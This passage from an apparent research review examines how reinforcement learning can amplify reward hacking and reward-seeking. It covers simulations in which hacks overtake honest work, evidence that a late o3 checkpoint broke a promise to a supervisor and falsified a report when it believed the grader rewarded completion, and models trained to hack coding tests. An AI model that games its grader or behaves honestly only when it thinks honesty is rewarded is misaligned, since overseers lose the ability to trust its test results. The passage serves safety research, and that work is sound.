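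Measuring safety before RL is most useful in this case, because the starting split between the two motives decides the outcome and the training results don't reveal that split later. But the measurement has to include situations in which the two motives lead to different behaviour, because a metric that uses only prompts like those in training would give every starting split the same score.

### An honest solution against a hack that always works

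Equal rewards are a special case, since a hack often earns more than honest work. In Geodesic's simulation of hacking, mentioned earlier, honest work earns 0.8 on average because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, while a hack always earns 1 and a failure earns nothing. Let f be the share of honest attempts and h the share of hacks. From the equation for η, the hack gains on honest work whenever

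h/f > (0.8 − R̄) / (1 − R̄).

| Average reward R̄ | Hacks gain if they are at least this common relative to honest attempts |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 33% |
| 0.79 | 5% |
| 0.8 or more | Any share |

The threshold falls to zero as the model improves, so long enough training always favours the hack in this model.

However, hacks can take a very long time to overtake honest attempts. Suppose the model starts with 90% failures, 9% honest attempts and 1% hacks. When we solve the equations numerically, honest attempts pass 90% after about 19 units of training time, and hacks overtake them only after about 1,800. If the model starts with 9.9% honest attempts and 0.1% hacks, overtaking takes roughly 150 times as long. A low starting rate of hacks could therefore keep them from overtaking honest attempts for longer than any real training run lasts.

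These times assume that every update uses exact averages, but sampling can shorten them. With the first set of starting shares, about 4% of groups of eight responses to a prompt contain at least one hack and no honest attempt. In those groups, the hack is the only success to reinforce.

Geodesic shows how strong this effect can be with simulated runs in which two equally rewarded actions start out equally likely. With large batches and small updates, the runs stayed fairly close together. With small batches and large updates, they ended with very different mixtures of the two actions, depending on what each run had sampled in its first few steps. No base-model metric could predict these differences, because all the runs started from the same model.

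### A disposition that grew during o3's training

Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately put their policies into the model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead looked for a disposition that developed during a company's own training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they studied four checkpoints from the RL run behind OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training.

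The disposition is reward-seeking, which they define as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Suppose one model tries to please the grader and another tries to do what its developers intend. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two act identically and score alike on an ordinary test.

The researchers separated these possibilities by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on synthetic documents in which the grader prefers one harmless coding style, such as double quotes, and users prefer the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how an AI responds. If the first copy uses double quotes at rate R₁ and the second at rate R₂, the measure is

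gap = ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)].

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents have to give two parties opposing preferences because models otherwise tend to assume that the parties agree. In preliminary tests, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a style and inferred that the leadership did too.

Højmark and colleagues used three style choices and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. They included both ways of assigning the preferences in each pairing, which gave 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, and tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations. In all three pairings that included the grader, the average gap in its favour rose from the early to the late checkpoint. The other pairings changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints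 simply absorb documents better. The rise was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on longer agentic exercises and on coding tasks that involved a moral dilemma.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses this. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

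| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Averaged over the two beliefs, the rate of broken promises rose from 32% to 48%. The difference in that rate between the two beliefs rose far more, from 16 points to 78. The late checkpoint therefore looks more honest than the early one in a safety test that leads it to believe honesty earns reward, and much less honest in a test that suggests the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

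Simpler measures largely missed the change. On tests designed to draw out reward-seeking, both the early and late checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of their written reasoning and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of cases.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120B, each to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. They think this version learned its intended preference less thoroughly and that the original model already favoured the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points for the hacking version of GPT-OSS and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15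 points for the hacking version and 2 for the original.

The o3 result comes from a single RL run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The earliest checkpoint had already been through some RL, so the study cannot show whether a measurement before RL would have predicted the rise. A developer who finds no gap in a new model can't rule out reward-seeking, because the model may not have absorbed the documents. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably.

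### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

RL might strengthen reward-seeking because working out what the grader rewards can help in almost every environment, unlike a trick that works on only one kind of test.

*Physics of RL* turns this into a simple model. Let p be the probability that a response reasons about reward, s the success rate of such responses and l the success rate of the others. The expected reward in one environment is

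ps + (1 − p)l.

RL raises p only while s is greater than l. In a narrow training run, the model practises each environment so much that l can reach s while p is still small, and reward-seeking then stops growing. Adding environments makes this less likely if the habit of reasoning about reward transfers between them and local skills do not.

As a rough illustration, suppose a run has 1,000 updates, split evenly across its environments, and each update that rewards a strategy adds 0.01 to its log-odds. With ten environments, a strategy that works in only one of them gets 100 updates, which multiply its odds by 2.7. With 100 environments, it gets ten updates, which raise its odds by about 10%. A strategy that works in every environment gets all 1,000 updates in both cases, enough to take it from 0.01% of responses to 69%. More varied training therefore favours the general strategy more strongly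 over the narrow one, with the same amount of compute.

*Physics of RL* finds an approximate scaling law relating the initial probability of reward-seeking to the number of training environments it takes for reward-seeking to dominate. The relationship is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold reduction in the initial probability multiplies the number of environments by about the same factor. If that factor were 3, a developer who made reward-seeking a hundred times rarer before RL would lose the whole benefit by training on nine times as many environments. A threshold for a base-model metric that looks safe when RL uses few environments could therefore be unsafe when it uses many.

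Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several RL pipelines and models. The framework similarly predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

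Variety in the training tasks also favours good general strategies, such as reading the instructions carefully. Whether these or reward-seeking gain more depends on how much reward each earns. The o3 results are consistent with the prediction but do not test it, because Højmark and colleagues followed one run over time rather than comparing runs with more and less varied tasks. Longer training could strengthen reward-seeking even if variety made no difference.

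### How much the artificial cases count for

An obvious objection to the Alice and Bob experiment is that the researchers created the link between behaviours themselves. They taught the model to refuse one set whenever it answered the other, and RL then selected the policy that earned reward. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary pretraining or SFT creates such links. The switch was also unusually easy, because the first few words of a response, or the language of its reasoning, determined everything that followed.

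Barzdukas and colleagues accept that their examples are unlikely to resemble natural failures closely. They defend the examples partly as a way to test methods of predicting how a model will generalise, since the right answer is known in advance. They also argue that the labels stand for something real, because leading models can often tell a test from actual use, and some reason openly about how a grader will score them. The effect survived without labels, without names and in a model with 27 billion parameters, which partly answers the concern about realism. But the researchers mostly changed these features one at a time, and report that changing all of them together was difficult.

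The experiment refutes the claim that two models with the same scores before RL must behave alike after the same RL. A single counterexample is enough for that, even an artificial one, but it doesn't show how often developers will meet such a case.

The toy models are weaker evidence than the experiment. Geodesic writes that its simulations "definitely aren't proof" that large models behave this way, and notes that they cover a single task and depend on how it parametrised the policy. *Physics of RL* likewise calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that every response is either reward-seeking or not. It proposes building language models in which researchers can measure quantities such as the skill gap and the transfer between environments, and then checking whether the equations hold.

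Experiments described earlier partly test the amplification account. In the tiny transformer that answered multiplication questions, the wrong answers that started out rarer nearly vanished when each worked on only one question, as amplification predicts. But two of the small mathematics models started with similar shares of each solution format and settled on different formats, with the second model settling on the less accurate one. A rule based only on starting shares and rewards would not have predicted that result.
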